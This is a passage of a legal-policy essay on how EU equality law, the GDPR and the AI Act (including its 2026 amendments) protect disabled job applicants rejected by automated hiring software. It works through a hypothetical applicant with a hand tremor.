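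Software also cannot easily determine whether an accommodation is reasonable. Buyl and colleagues ask how much an employer should invest and how much a limitation matters during an assessment, and neither question has a clear numerical answer. Captions for a recorded question cost very little, but rebuilding a game-based test for one blind applicant could be expensive. The cost per employer would be lower if the vendor paid for the work once and sold the accessible version to hundreds of employers. Someone would have to choose a threshold before a program could make such decisions.

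They therefore suggest two less ambitious uses of AI. In the first, the software recommends accommodations to a human recruiter, who decides what to offer. A mistaken suggestion does less harm than a mistaken score, because the recruiter can ask the applicant whether it would help. The software would also help recruiters who do not know what they can offer. Its main weakness is that it still relies on applicants to disclose a need. An employer could reduce that problem by showing every applicant the available accommodations before the assessment starts, which would not require AI.

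The second use is to audit hiring systems for patterns of bias. Auditors who only compare selection rates will face the problems of small groups and missing records described above. Constructed tests are more promising. Trewin suggested running systems on sets of test cases that represent a wide range of disabled people, and Glazko and colleagues used a similar approach when they gave GPT-4 two versions of a CV. Auditors can repeat such tests as often as they like, so small numbers are no longer a problem, and no real applicant has to reveal a disability.

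However, constructed tests can only reveal problems that someone thought to include, which is a good reason to have disabled people help design them. Buyl and De Bie count such blind spots among the inherent limits of AI fairness, and quote a technology worker on how companies discover the problems their tests miss: "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". Public complaints are a poor safeguard in hiring, because a rejected applicant may never learn that the software measured reading speed when the employer wanted to test arithmetic.

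## What EU law required in 2022 and requires now

Buyl and colleagues examined three EU laws. Two already applied in 2022: the Employment Equality Directive of 2000, which forbids discrimination at work, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. The third, the AI Act, was still a proposal. The EU adopted it in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. Its main rules on hiring software will not apply until 2 December 2027. For now, disabled applicants rejected by software must rely mostly on the two older laws.

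A hypothetical case illustrates how far those laws go. Elena, who has a hand tremor, applies for a job in an accounts department. The employer uses a timed online numeracy test that requires precise mouse movements. An hour after finishing it, she receives a rejection email that gives no reasons.

### The Employment Equality Directive

The directive clearly covers Elena's test. Article 3(1)(a) covers selection criteria and recruitment conditions, and Article 5 requires employers to provide reasonable accommodation. Buyl and colleagues rely on these two articles when they apply the duty to the whole hiring process. The employer has this duty even if a vendor designed the test.

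If Elena asked to type her answers and the employer refused because the vendor did not offer that option, she would have a strong case. A paper version of a numeracy test is cheap, so the employer could hardly call it a disproportionate burden. Buyl and colleagues are right to equate such a refusal with discrimination. The directive's definition of discrimination does not mention refusing reasonable accommodation, but the UN convention's definition does, and the EU Court of Justice has interpreted the directive in line with the convention since its *HK Danmark* judgment of 2013.

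If Elena was afraid to disclose her tremor and didn't ask for accommodation, her position is weaker. She could claim indirect discrimination, arguing that a seemingly neutral test put people with her disability at a particular disadvantage. But the directive makes an exception where national law already obliges the employer to remove the disadvantage through accommodation, so the employer could argue that Elena should have asked for it.

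In one respect, the directive suits disability better than group fairness tests do. Its definition of indirect discrimination refers to people with "a particular disability", so Elena can compare people with tremors, rather than all disabled applicants, with everyone else. In 2021 the Court also held that a difference of treatment among disabled people can be discrimination, in a case where a Polish hospital had paid an allowance to some of its disabled workers and not to others. A good average pass rate for disabled applicants therefore gives little protection to an employer that excludes everyone with a tremor.

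Article 10 is supposed to help with proof. If Elena establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. Buyl and colleagues list this as a legal risk for employers, but Elena must establish those facts first, and all she has is an email. She does not know whether the software counted her speed, what the cut-off was or how close she came to it.

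The Court considered a similar problem in *Meister* (2012), in which a German company had twice rejected an engineer without an interview. It held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else. However, a national court may count an employer's refusal to disclose any information as one of the facts that support a presumption of discrimination. That gives Elena some leverage, though she cannot know how much weight a judge will give to the employer's silence. Statistics on applicants with tremors would help, but few employers have them. Her best evidence may be a practice version of the test, which she can use to show how much the mouse slows her down.

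### Data protection law

Binns and Kirkham argued in 2021 that using data protection law could sometimes get around the weak enforcement of British equality law. EU Court of Justice rulings since then have made the same strategy more promising in the EU.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Buyl and colleagues conclude that hiring systems "shall not be fully automated" and that humans must play a decisive role.

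This is good advice, but it is stricter than the law. Article 22 permits full automation if it is necessary for entering into a contract, if legislation authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Europe's data protection authorities accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. Under the contract or consent exception, Elena could still demand that a person review her result.

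The rules are stricter for data about disability, which is special category data. Buyl and colleagues list two GDPR exceptions that may allow employers to process it: Article 9(2)(b), for obligations under employment law, and Article 9(2)(g), for substantial public interest. The first can allow an employer to record that Elena needs a keyboard, but it does not allow software to make a fully automated decision from that record, because Article 22(4) permits such decisions only with explicit consent or for substantial public interest. The paper's proposal that software should recommend accommodations to a recruiter therefore fits the law better than a program that adjusts scores by itself.

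In 2022 an employer could hope to avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter click to approve each rejection. The Court made this much harder in December 2023 with its judgment in C-634/21, on the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, scoring Elena's test is probably an automated decision if the employer rejects nearly everyone below the cut-off, even if a recruiter sends the rejections. National courts have not yet settled how heavily an employer must rely on a score for this to apply in hiring.

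A February 2025 judgment, C-203/22, adds a right that could help Elena prove her case. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests. If Elena learns from such an explanation that the software counted speed, she can use that fact under Article 10 of the directive. This right is probably the biggest improvement for applicants since the 2022 paper, although it depends on Article 22 applying.

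Buyl and colleagues also recommend a rigorous data protection impact assessment, which Article 35 requires before processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. They want employers to use it to identify risks for disabled applicants and arrange accommodation. Article 35 also requires employers to seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate", which supports consulting disabled people. But employers do not have to publish the assessment, so Elena may never see it. Binns and Kirkham similarly suggest that a recruiter may need to evaluate a hiring system before buying it.

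#### Proxies and anonymised data

The slides give proxies and anonymised data as examples of a legal gap around "non-personal data", but the two raise different problems. A proxy such as a gap in a named applicant's CV is personal data, and the legal question is whether it is also health data, which has special protection.

The Court addressed inferred data of this kind in C-184/20, about six weeks after the talk in Seoul. A Lithuanian law required some people to declare their private interests online, including their partner's name. The Court held that the name was special category data because it could indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. In 2024 the Court went further and treated orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though customers may be buying for someone else.

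By this reasoning, an eighteen-month CV gap that suggests illness could count as health data. But people also leave work to raise children or travel, and the Court has not ruled on CVs. If every gap were health data, employers would need a special exception to read an ordinary CV, and judges may be reluctant to accept that. The rulings have only partly closed the legal gap that Buyl and colleagues saw.

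Truly anonymous data remains outside the GDPR, so a vendor can train a model on anonymised records, and the model can learn to penalise career breaks. The GDPR applies again once the software scores an applicant. The Employment Equality Directive has always applied regardless of the type of data, because a neutral criterion can be indirect discrimination whether or not it reveals anything about health. A safeguard is missing at the training stage, before any applicant has been rejected.

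### The AI Act as adopted

The AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. It places most duties on the provider, the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market, and some on the deployer, here the employer. Buyl and colleagues welcomed three features of the 2021 proposal: debiasing, human oversight and a public database. All three remain in the final Act, but they will help Elena less than the slides suggest.

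The obligation to debias is in Article 10(2), and the adopted version requires providers to examine their data for bias and take measures against it. The slides present debiasing as a new obligation under Article 10(5), but that paragraph only permitted providers to use sensitive data for debiasing.

Buyl and colleagues criticised the proposal's requirement that data be "free of error" as "impossible thus ineffective". The legislators evidently agreed, since the final Article 10(3) requires error-free data only "to the best extent possible". It also requires data to be sufficiently representative, which will be hard to achieve for rare impairments.

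Under Article 14, a human supervisor must be able to disregard or override the system's output, as the authors had hoped. This protects Elena only if the supervisor has some reason to doubt her score. The supervisor can't tell from a low score alone whether it was caused by a slow hand or poor arithmetic.

The database has moved from Article 60 to Article 71. Providers must register their high-risk systems in it, so advocacy groups will be able to see which recruitment products are on the market. Private employers do not have to register which products they use, so Elena could not look up which one had rejected her.

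#### Remedies for applicants

The most serious criticism in the slides was that the proposal gave affected people no remedies. The adopted Act contains two. One is Article 86, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, which entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge unfair or discriminatory decisions without such explanations.

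A more sceptical view, published by AlgoSoc, is that the new right may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right. That is a fair worry after the Court's recent rulings, but Article 86, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, also covers cases in which a recruiter makes a real decision with the software's help.

The other remedy, in Article 85, is a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article does not entitle Elena to compensation or a new hearing. According to the European Commission's *Recital 170* page, the legislators' reason was that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies". Elena's difficulty in proving her case under the directive suggests that this is too optimistic. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate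 AI liability law that would have made evidence easier to obtain, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. EU law has therefore only partly met the criticism in the slides.

#### Emotion recognition and accessibility

Two other parts of the adopted Act matter to disabled applicants, and one is already in force. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists emotion recognition in workplaces among the practices banned since February 2025, and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job candidates. An employer in the EU may no longer use software that labels an applicant's face "happy" or "angry" in a video interview, as the software in Luria and colleagues' study did. The 2021 proposal had required only that people be told about such systems. The ban may not cover software that measures eye contact without inferring an emotion from it, so an autistic applicant could still lose points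 for looking away.

The other part requires high-risk systems to meet accessibility standards. The European Disability Forum called this a "partial victory" but thought the agreement as a whole did too little for human rights. The requirement should help blind applicants whose screen readers cannot read a test, but it will not apply to hiring software until December 2027.

### The 2026 amendments

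The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for recruitment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. One reason was the lack of technical standards that providers could follow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard for the Act in October 2026. The rights in Articles 85 and 86 already formally apply, but Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and probably has little effect on hiring until the rules defining those systems apply.

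The amended Article 111(2) is less conspicuous than the delay but could matter more. It applies the Act's rules for high-risk systems to products already on the market before the deadline only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The law firm Cooley explains that selling one unit in time exempts other units of the same type and model. A vendor that sells a numeracy test to one employer in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting those rules. Read literally, the exemption also removes an applicant's right to an explanation under Article 86. The ban on emotion recognition still applies, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Vendors that often update their models may lose the exemption quickly, depending on what regulators consider a significant change.

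The regulation also replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a. The old paragraph allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use special category data to detect and correct bias. Article 4a extends this permission to employers that deploy such systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. They can use it before 2027, but it does not require them to look for bias.

The Commission wanted to allow this whenever it was necessary. The EU's data protection bodies objected in January 2026, the National Law Review reports. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), the legislators then restored the test of strict necessity. An employer must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once it has corrected the bias.

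These conditions protect applicants' privacy, but they limit what an audit can find. Employers could not easily pool their records to get enough applicants with tremors, because each would have to let others see its data. Article 4a also gives people no new reason to disclose a disability. The strict test may lead employers to use constructed applications, which count as synthetic data.

### Poe's objection to fairness corrections

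Finding bias is legally safer than correcting it. Poe (2023), in *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law*, argues that technical corrections for group disparities often depart systematically from equal treatment, and that vendors already sell hiring systems with such corrections. Suppose a program requires 27 correct answers from women and 30 from men, so that equal shares of each pass. A man who gets 28 fails because of his sex. The Court of Justice allows employers to favour the under-represented sex only within narrow limits, and in 2000 it rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to less qualified candidates of that sex. Poe's objection is strong against separate cut-offs for men and women.

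It is much weaker against accommodation. Article 5 of the directive requires employers to treat disabled people differently where they need it, and a keyboard or extra time lets Elena meet the same standard of numeracy as everyone else. *Disruptive, yet inclusive AI* (Palmirotta, 2025) describes reasonable accommodation as a "dynamic duty" that applies to AI systems. Article 7(2) also allows national measures that promote disabled people's integration into work. France, for example, requires employers with at least 20 staff to fill 6% of their jobs with disabled people.

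Part of the objection applies even to disability. Article 7 is addressed to governments, so an employer that lowers the cut-off for disabled applicants on its own initiative would need support in national law. A lower cut-off also does little for applicants who need more time. For disability, there are therefore both legal and statistical reasons to change the test rather than the cut-off.

### What equality bodies can do

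Few people in Elena's position will sue over one rejection, so they depend largely on public bodies that can investigate for them. Article 77 of the AI Act gives such bodies access to documents that providers and deployers must keep under the Act. It is meant for bodies like Unia, where Roekens worked in 2022. Under the 2026 amendments, these bodies must send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or employer if necessary. This adds a step, but equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to approach a company directly.

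If the documents do not show whether a system discriminates, an equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test. In Elena's case, the testers could enter the same correct answers at different mouse speeds and compare the scores. However, there will be few documents to request about hiring software before December 2027, and perhaps none about exempt products.

Directive 2024/1499 may help sooner. It gave member states until June 2026 to ensure that equality bodies can investigate disability discrimination at work and take part in court cases about it. These powers do not depend on how the AI Act classifies the software or when a vendor first sold it. Previously, EU law required equality bodies for race and sex but not for disability.
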